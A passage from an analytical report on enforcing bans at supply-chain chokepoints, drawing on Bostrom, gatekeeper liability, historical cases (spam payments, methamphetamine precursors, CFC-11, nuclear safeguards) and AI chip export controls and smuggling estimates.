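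Leaks add up over time, though. At 500 chips a year, smugglers would have 10,000 after 20 years if the chips lasted that long. If each chip is useful for only five years, they never have more than 2,500 working chips. The ban holds as long as the number of chips leaked each year, multiplied by the years each stays useful, is less than the number a violator needs. If a violator needs 10,000 chips and each lasts five years, the enforcer can tolerate a leak of just under 2,000 a year, even if one violator collects them all.

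A tolerance of 2,000 chips a year becomes stricter as the lawful trade grows. If the factories sell 100,000 chips a year, the enforcer can lose track of 2% of them. If they sell a million, it has to keep track of at least 99.8%. The enforcer's job therefore gets harder even if the smugglers become no more skilful.

How much evasion a ban can tolerate depends on the harm as well as the quantity. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. One is a bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape destruction, so civilization would survive if an enforcer missed a few teams. The other is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, so an enforcer must stop every team. By contrast, greenhouse gases take time to reach dangerous levels, and governments can punish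 polluters afterwards, so it is tolerable if a few escape.

If the tolerance is very low, reducing the number of would-be violators helps little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from destructive technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilization. It might be anywhere from one to many thousands, and halving the number of attackers matters only if the number needed lies between the old number and the new one. If the possibilities are spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, that range contains 5% to 10% of them.

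### Five conditions

For a control point to work as a chokepoint, it should meet five conditions:

1. The input is necessary, so violators cannot reach the prohibited thing without it.
2. Few parties hold it.
3. Its movement is visible, at least in the quantities that matter.
4. The holders can refuse access to it.
5. Violators would need a long time to replace the source.

Necessity is the hardest condition to do without, because controlling an input won't stop somebody who doesn't need it. More staff can make up for an input having many holders, and tolerating more leakage can make up for poor visibility. Holders can refuse to supply a physical input such as a chip, but they can't withhold a method that is already on the internet.

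Slow replacement is easy to overlook because a map of today's network does not show it. Arresting street dealers does little to a drug network that can recruit new ones within days. Slow replacement also keeps optimization low, because the limit on harm multiplies with each new plan the enforcer has to draw for a new source.

People can strengthen some of these conditions. Bostrom proposes reducing the number of holders of DNA synthesis machines from thousands of laboratories to a few closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order. In AI, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives a similar role to companies that rent out computing power. These companies could keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. Policy can also keep replacement slow. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that used less energy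 or a smaller plant would make it easier to produce bomb material outside the existing controls.

### Relying on gatekeepers

The holder of a chokepoint is often a private company, and the enforcer needs it to turn some customers away. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines when the law should require this. *Gatekeeper liability* makes private parties responsible for other people's misconduct if they could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation. An auditor, for example, can refuse to approve a company's false accounts. Such liability is most likely to work under four conditions:

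- The misconduct is serious, and any penalties that the state can realistically impose on wrongdoers will not deter it.
- Gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers to wrongdoers.
- The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The reliable prevention requirement largely overlaps with necessity, few holders, refusal and slow replacement. A dishonest company does not need its honest auditor if it can find a different one, just as a chip factory does not need its toolmaker if it can buy from another. Detection at a reasonable cost corresponds to visible movement. The other two conditions concern whether it is worth making gatekeepers liable at all, which the network model cannot show.

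Kraakman's list also includes the gatekeeper's willingness to act, which a map of suppliers doesn't show. A toolmaker earns more with every machine it sells, so it has a reason not to look closely at a doubtful customer. An auditor has the same problem, because the company it audits pays its fees. To control a node, the enforcer therefore has to make refusing a sale more profitable than making it, or check the sales itself.

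Strong penalties can make gatekeepers too cautious. Some banks have withdrawn from Caribbean countries to avoid being punished for handling criminals' money, and lawful customers lost their services too. If a toolmaker did the same, an honest factory would have no other supplier. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that such liability is justified only if, combined with existing penalties, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that giving companies the power to inspect and punish others can create a large area of unaccountable authority if lawmakers design the arrangement badly.

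### Easy nukes

A nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers the method in the 1930s and has to decide what to do about it.

Glass would still be a necessary input, but it would fail the other four conditions. Almost everybody has some, so the minimum cut is close to the entire population. Nobody notices when glass changes hands, its owners need no one's permission to use it, and people can make more.

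Secrecy would not last, because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments could ban glass production and confiscate windows, but broken pieces would remain scattered for a long time, and no civilization could give up metal. In the optimistic case, where law and order survive, Bostrom expects that enforcement would come to depend on paid informants, frequent police raids on homes, constant digital monitoring and harsh punishments for possession, perhaps including execution on the spot.

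Ordinary policing would fail because there would be too many attackers. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon even if they were certain to be punished. In a world of eight billion people, that would mean at least 8,000 attackers. Police who stopped 90% of them would still fail to prevent about 800 explosions. If 90% of ordinary plans would stop any given attacker, independently of the rest, finding a plan that stopped all 8,000 would take about 1,200 bits of optimization, compared with three bits for 20 attackers. No quantilizer could offer a useful limit on harm while optimizing that strongly.

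A state could avoid such a search by watching everyone. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. Running it might take little optimization, since the same simple rule would apply to everyone. But a weak optimizer in charge of it would hold enormous power, and Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion.

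Every country would also need to take part. One state that refused to monitor its citizens would give attackers a place to work, so stopping them could require a global authority able to overrule governments. The system would have to be ready before a dangerous discovery was made, because building it would take years and the discovery might spread within days.

Bostrom leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered. Even if one does, for several years using it might require special equipment and training that only a few laboratories have. During that time, governments could screen the staff and control the equipment. A chokepoint that lasts only a few years would still give them time to prepare other defences.

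## How chokepoint enforcement has worked outside AI

Governments and companies have enforced prohibitions at chokepoints for decades, and for some of these efforts there are detailed records of how violators responded. Four are especially useful here: card payments for goods advertised by spam, the chemicals for making methamphetamine, a gas that damages the ozone layer, and the material for nuclear weapons.

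### Card payments for spam-advertised goods

A seller of counterfeit pills needs many services to make money from spam email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced one sale. A network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra, with a link to a web address that the seller had registered in Russia. A computer in China directed the buyer's browser to a machine in Brazil, which displayed the shop. The payment page came from Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

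Levchenko and colleagues looked for the narrowest point in this chain by gathering nearly a billion web addresses from spam that arrived between August and October 2010 and placing more than 100 orders. Payment records for 76 of the purchases showed which bank had collected the money. Only 13 banks appeared in these records, and three of them served the sellers of more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

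Other links in the chain were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a seller could replace a domain for less than a dollar, and could buy access to a thousand hijacked computers for $5 to $200. A new account for accepting cards, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

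Hardly anyone tried to cut sellers off from their banks until 2011, when Visa tightened its rules and the owners of counterfeited brands began to complain about individual accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results in *Priceless*, using two years of orders from 40 sales organizations and records of about 170 complaints. An investigator began each complaint by buying a counterfeit product, usually for a few tens of dollars. The card network traced the payment to the seller's bank and threatened to fine the bank unless it acted. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account went out of use within 30 days. The seller could also lose the money the bank had held back to cover refunds, often more than $1 million.

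Accounts also close for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what happened to their next order after an account disappeared with and without a complaint:

| Type of seller | Complaint? | Accounts | Next order used the same bank | Next order used another bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
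| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints forced pharmacies to change banks, but they didn't stop card sales any more often than ordinary closures did. Complaints seem to have done more damage to sellers of counterfeit software, although the 38% represents only six accounts. Events in that trade make the figure easier to believe. In November 2011, one large software manufacturer began pursuing every program selling its products and every new account they opened. One program, OEMPay, told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a member of a Russian-language forum reported that all the counterfeit software programs had closed.

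Two programs found a gap in the procedure. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so the programs stopped selling products from the manufacturer that complained and kept selling everyone else's. Pharmacies tried something similar by replacing branded drugs with generic equivalents.

Sellers also tried to keep investigators out. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to check their orders, and some demanded scans of identity documents. These checks drove away genuine customers too, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of orders were still going through. Other sellers disguised their payments. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery store. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

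Switching to other forms of payment worked badly. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examined the leaked records of vDOS, a service that attacked websites for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch.

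Sellers therefore needed card payments because most buyers wanted to pay by card, although the sellers themselves would have taken almost any kind of money. They also had few banks to choose from and needed time to find a new one. Of the five conditions for a chokepoint, visibility was the least well met, because the enforcers could see an account only by buying something through it. Reporting an account took little ingenuity, since they could make the same complaint every time. Staying undercover was harder. McCoy and colleagues needed a supply of new cards, names, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and had to work with several card issuers because some shops blocked cards from particular banks. An enforcer in this position is partly doing a pursuit task, but it can tolerate a lot of leakage because it only has to make the business unprofitable.

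### Methamphetamine precursors

A *precursor* is a chemical that becomes part of the finished drug. Most makers of methamphetamine have used ephedrine or pseudoephedrine as the precursor, and both are also ingredients of asthma and cold medicines. Making either one takes a large industrial plant. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a Correctional News report on an investigation by the Portland *Oregonian*. The United States did not control those factories, so its enforcers worked further down the supply chain, among importers, tablet makers and mail-order firms.

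In 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) acted against two large suppliers. The DEA's *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996) describes the case against one of them, Clifton Pharmaceuticals in Pennsylvania. Import declarations showed that several importers were bringing in huge quantities of both chemicals and that Clifton was their main customer. Clifton sold mostly to three mail-order firms, whose products kept turning up in illegal laboratories in California. Agents bought 20 million tablets undercover for $180,000, searched the plant in May and seized 25 metric tons of the two chemicals.

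Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

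It is hard to say how much of this was due to the raids. Rules on ephedrine tablets took effect that August, and between March 1994 and May 1995 American diplomacy had helped to block 19.7 metric tons of ephedrine abroad. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, lists a 70-point fall in purity after the company closures and a 68-point fall after the new rules. These two figures probably measure the same event. They are good evidence that a sudden precursor shortage can disrupt the drug market, but weaker evidence of what closing a company achieves.

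The recovery was part of a much longer pattern, in which producers answered each new control by changing their source:

- In 1980, the United States restricted P2P, the precursor most laboratories then used. Producers made their own P2P from uncontrolled chemicals, and later turned to ephedrine.
- In 1989, it regulated ephedrine powder but exempted tablets. Agents found the first tablets in an illegal laboratory within a month.
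- In 1994 and 1995, it extended the rules to ephedrine tablets. Producers changed to pseudoephedrine tablets.
- Laws of 1996 and 2000 limited sales of pseudoephedrine products but exempted blister packs, so producers bought cold medicines in blister packs.
- Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of those medicines. More of the drug then came from Mexico.

The last change shows that catching producers does not necessarily reduce supply. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that introduced the restrictions at different times. It found that the number of laboratories fell by 36%, but found no change in consumption, drug arrests or the price adjusted for quality. A later study in Giommoni and colleagues' review found that prices rose by 30% to 55%, and estimated that imports had prevented most of the increase that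 would otherwise have occurred.

Mexico then restricted the chemicals too. Production there fell in 2007 and 2008, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but rose again as traffickers got around the controls, in part by returning to P2P. The UN drugs office (UNODC) reports in *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* that after 2022, as more of the chemicals for P2P came under international control, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024. In testimony to the US Sentencing Commission, Wagner (2025) put the purity of methamphetamine on American streets above 90%, about the same as before the raids of 1995.

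High profits helped producers keep finding new sources. In January 1996, a 25-kilogram barrel of ephedrine that cost about $1,800 on the legal market sold to traffickers for $60,000 to $80,000. The controls had made the ingredient more than 30 times as expensive, but it was still worth buying. Even with a poor yield of 50%, a barrel would make about 12 kilograms of methamphetamine, worth over $300,000 at the top California price the DEA reported.

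Two conditions failed because producers could substitute one precursor for another and could change suppliers in weeks or months. The enforcers needed only ordinary detective work to find Clifton, since its suppliers had declared their imports to the government. But they had to keep anticipating the next substitute, and they were slow to act when they found one. The DEA drafted the law on ephedrine tablets in 1990, Congress passed it in 1993, and the detailed rules took effect in 1995.

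The review also allows a rough estimate of how much optimization this kind of task takes. Of the 37 controls that Giommoni and colleagues examined, 14 had a useful effect. If these controls are typical of what competent officials propose, then p is about 0.38 and the task needs only 1.4 bits. But few of the effects lasted, and if only two of the 37 counted as lasting successes, the task would need about 4.2 bits. The rest failed because they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or left suppliers another source or route.

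Regulating a substitute chemical appears to have disrupted the cocaine supply. Cocaine producers use potassium permanganate, which the United States had regulated since 1989, but sodium permanganate can replace it. American production and exports of the sodium compound surged in the early 2000s, and the government regulated it in 2006. Cocaine prices then doubled, purity fell by 35%, and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%. Studies that tracked price, purity and use for five to eight years found little or no recovery. Other changes in the cocaine trade may have contributed.

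### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam, but it destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the planet from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to phase out CFC production by 2010. It applied the controls at the factories, and each government was responsible for those in its territory.

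Scientists could check compliance without visiting any factory. CFC-11 has no natural source, so if its concentration falls more slowly than it should, somebody is releasing more of it. The overall concentration does not show where the gas comes from, but monitoring stations also record short peaks when the wind carries polluted air past them. Researchers can combine many of these peaks with a computer model of the winds to estimate which region released the gas and how much.

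A 2018 study reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly increased after 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China, which was releasing about 7,000 metric tons a year more than before. That was only 40% to 60% of the estimated global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The remaining 5,000 to 10,000 tons or so a year came from places that nobody had identified, and the stations could not detect emissions from Africa, South America or other parts of Asia.

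The emissions soon fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates that eastern China released about 5,000 tons in 2019, compared with some 7,200 tons a year before 2013. Global emissions dropped by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level. NASA scientist Qing Liang, quoted in Meteorological Technology International's *NASA-funded network tracks the rise and fall of ozone pollutants*, attributes the drop to action in China and perhaps elsewhere. The timing supports this, but atmospheric measurements can't show why a factory stopped.

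The violators adapted mainly by producing CFC-11 secretly after the legal supply ended. There is little sign that they found a way to hide it once scientists were looking, and it is hard to see how they could have, short of moving to a region without monitoring stations. Some of the damage will come later, because the foam and other products from those years may still hold between 90,000 and 725,000 tons of the gas.

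Visibility saved this control, although it took about five years to do so. The source was evidently replaceable, since somebody resumed large-scale production after the official phase-out. The treaty could survive that because it can tolerate a lot of leakage, whereas an enforcer that had to prevent the first thousand tons would have failed. In Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*, Rigby said the increase was not enough to undo the ozone layer's recent recovery, though it could delay a full recovery if it persisted.

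Tracing the gas took great scientific skill but very little of the kind of optimization that makes an enforcer dangerous, because the researchers were estimating a quantity rather than planning how to defeat an opponent. Finding and closing particular factories was a pursuit task for the Chinese authorities, who already had police and inspectors to do it.

### Safeguards on fissile material

The explosive in a nuclear weapon is *fissile material*, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects this material under agreements with countries to check that they are not turning it into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept these *safeguards* on all their nuclear material.

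The Agency bases its inspections on the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that somebody could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, a little more than the 6 or so in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. The Agency checks material more often if it is closer to being usable in a weapon. It aims to detect a missing significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of plutonium in spent reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

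Inspectors compare an operator's records with what they find at the site. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave cameras and seals between visits. This works well for solid items such as fuel rods. It is harder at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, because the plutonium is spread through tanks and pipes. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and more frequent measurements reduce this problem but do not remove it.

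States that wanted weapons mostly avoided the inspected sites:

- India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use, without IAEA safeguards.
- Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, is widely believed to have made plutonium in a reactor that France helped it to build.
- Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands.
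- South Africa built its own enrichment plant and six bombs, then dismantled the bombs before joining the treaty in 1991.

None of these states belonged to the treaty when it built its weapons, so each could lawfully keep some sites closed to inspectors. North Korea did belong, and in 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, expelled the remaining inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspections had detected the discrepancy, but the Agency cannot seize material. It can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, whose members did not agree on any measure that stopped North Korea.

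A different weakness appeared in Iraq, a treaty member that ran a secret enrichment program during the 1980s while inspectors visited the material it had declared. The Agency learned the program's size only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples from the surroundings, where tiny particles can reveal secret enrichment.

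Fissile material is the most necessary of the inputs in these four cases, and it is slow to replace because a new source requires a reactor or an enrichment plant and usually years of work. This case fails the condition that holders can refuse access, because the holder may be the violator. A government with a reactor may want a bomb, whereas a bank has no desire to sell counterfeit pills itself. Checking declared material takes a lot of care but little ingenuity. Looking for undeclared plants takes much more ingenuity and usually depends on other states' intelligence services.

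Even so, the controls have probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and over sixty years later nine do. Safeguards account for only part of the difference, because alliances, cost and diplomatic pressure also discouraged governments from trying to build them.

### How long the controls lasted

The cases differ most in how fast each side could move:

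| Control | Time violators needed to get around it | Time enforcers needed to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Days or weeks to open a new account | Usually under 30 days after a complaint |
| Methamphetamine precursors | About a month to change from powder to tablets | About five years to regulate tablets |
| CFC-11 | Unknown, but under three years after the phase-out | About five years to detect the rise, then a year or so to reverse it |
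| Fissile material | Usually years to build a secret source | A month to a year for declared material, with no limit for secret plants |

A control can outlast a violator's first response if the enforcer can respond about as quickly. The software manufacturer could do this because it could make the same complaint about each new account, but the DEA could not because each new precursor needed a new law. Seizing one supplier's goods and shutting it down may therefore cause little more than a few months of disruption unless somebody is ready to close the next source. Export controls on AI chips also have to keep up with new products and new routes.

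Chokepoint enforcement also works better when people have an acceptable alternative to the prohibited thing. Foam manufacturers could use other gases, so most had little reason to break the law. Buyers of counterfeit software could do without it or pay for the real thing. Methamphetamine users kept buying, which funded every switch to a new precursor. By this measure, a ban on training very large AI models might be hard to sustain, because the companies and governments that want such models would not readily accept smaller ones.

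Four well-known cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. The payment study covers sellers only until mid-2012, so it does not show whether the counterfeit software trade recovered afterward. People ran all four controls, so none of them tests an AI enforcer. An AI might have noticed Clifton's imports earlier or traced more card payments, and neither job would have needed much optimization. But faster analysis would not have got the tablet law through Congress or persuaded the Security Council to act on North Korea.

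## Controlling chip factories and the chips they sell

The supply chain for AI chips resembles the imaginary one with a single toolmaker, a few factories and thousands of buyers. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have used export controls on this chain to limit how much computing power reaches China. These controls are the main real test of a compute chokepoint, but they aim to hold back one country and let most others buy. A worldwide ban on large training runs would have to cover every buyer.

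### From design to finished chip

Making an advanced AI chip takes five main steps:

1. **Design.** A company lays out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. The leader is Nvidia, whose chips make up about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Google also designs AI chips, and Huawei is the leading designer in China.
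2. **Lithography.** A machine projects the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon, or wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns.
3. **Fabrication.** A factory builds up the transistors layer by layer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the dies for nearly all the leading AI chips. Samsung and Intel are its closest rivals, and SMIC is the leading factory company in China.
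4. **Memory.** An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies that can feed it data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.
5. **Packaging.** A factory mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a base with dense wiring. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia, but many other companies have packaging plants.

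Other companies then build the chips into servers and sell them, often through distributors.

A factory without EUV machines can still make AI chips, but its chips are weaker and it wastes more silicon. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. A designer can partly compensate with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will work at the same defect density.

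### The enforcer's job at each step

An enforcer could act at any of the five steps, but they differ greatly in how easily a rival can replace them. China's efforts since the controls began give the best evidence about that:

| Step | What the enforcer would do | How far China has got in replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Make designers refuse unlicensed buyers | Huawei designs its own chips, three to four years behind Nvidia's |
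| Lithography | License every EUV machine, along with its parts and repairs | Its own EUV machines are unlikely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | Check who will use each batch of wafers | SMIC will probably not pass the density TSMC reached in 2020 before the decade ends |
| Memory | Track every HBM stack from three companies | Its makers are two generations behind but expanding quickly |
| Packaging | Inspect many plants in many countries | It already has large, experienced companies |

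Lithography comes closest to meeting all five conditions for a chokepoint. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, each is the size of a bus, and customers depend on the company to keep them running. Developing the technology took about two decades. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China, and Epoch AI expects Chinese versions only after 2030. Using 2025 data, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Chinese toolmakers were gaining market share in several kinds of fabrication equipment, but that lithography remained one of their weakest areas.

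Factories are slow to replace too, even for a company that already knows the process. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A newcomer would also have to learn how to get enough working dies from each wafer.

The memory chokepoint looks shorter-lived. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. HBM is also harder to track than lithography machines, because memory makers sell millions of small stacks.

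Packaging may offer a way around the lithography controls. Huawei plans to stack one logic die on another, which fits more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. It has started with phone chips and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. China can still import most of the equipment for bonding two layers, but stacking more than two is much harder, and export controls cover some of the tools for it.

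Licensing an ASML machine takes little optimization, but getting the Dutch government to require the licence took years of diplomacy. The controls have spread from chips to memory and chipmaking tools, and each extension gives the enforcer more to do.

### What Chinese factories can still produce

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2024 it added controls on HBM. Epoch AI has estimated what Nvidia and Huawei will each produce in 2026, converting their chips to H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a comparable figure for the chips that Broadcom supplies to Google:

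| Producer | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2026 | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| Google's chips, through Broadcom | July to September 2026 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Huawei, all chips | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Huawei, only chips with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 240,000 | About 120,000 |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and less in the whole year than Google received in three months. Another 750,000 of Huawei's chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make. Huawei designed these chips for one stage of running finished models.

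*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping the controls and gives a very similar estimate. It puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI estimates, so the percentages do not seem to have been lowered to suit the argument.

Peak speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic speed for some work. Using only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1% of Nvidia's arithmetic speed in 2028 but 3.2% of its memory bandwidth.

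The controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). This money helps pay for the replacement supply chain.

A 4% share is a good result for keeping China behind but a poor one for enforcing a ban on clusters above a fixed size, which depends on how many chips China has, regardless of how many Nvidia makes. Huawei's 2026 production would fill four fifths of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for more than ten such sites. To stop anyone from building a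 site that size, a ban would need China's agreement well before 2030.

### Wafers and memory that reached Huawei

Some of Huawei's chips have come from factories that the controls were supposed to stop it from using. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence since 2020. Epoch AI reports that Huawei nevertheless obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another customer, Sophgo. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, found dies made by TSMC.

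Huawei got these wafers from TSMC, so it did not need another manufacturer like it. TSMC could have refused the order, but it did not know, or did not find out in time, who would use the dies. The buyer was paying TSMC, which therefore had little reason of its own to ask. An enforcer could require every buyer of large AI dies to account for the finished chips. Checking those accounts would take patience and access to records, but little search for clever plans.

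Chinese companies obtained memory more simply, by stockpiling about 13 million HBM stacks in the last few months of 2024, before the rules took effect. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain stockpiled or smuggled memory, and expects the stockpile to run out during the year. An enforcer can shorten the delay before a ban reduces supply by giving less warning.

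### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Smugglers have also brought finished chips into China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a consistent median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Because many of the chips were faster than the H100, the median is equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be around a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

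Epoch AI reached these figures by estimating the trade from both ends:

- **Chips leaving lawful channels.** The researchers collected criminal charges and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for cases that nobody had discovered. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents.
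- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, with anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips each. They then added an allowance for buyers who did not use these sellers. The median was 700,000.

Random draws from all these ranges produced the combined estimate, with more weight on the first method.

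The result depends most on how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. If investigators discovered half of the trade, the total was 300,000, but if they discovered a tenth, it was 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumed that they discovered about a quarter, partly because that is a typical figure for tax evasion, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.)

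Other estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but could not rule out a number as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later estimated about 378,000 chips for the two years. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

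Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A customs office could make the same comparison every month with a simple program, though such a gap does not prove smuggling, since countries often record trade differently.

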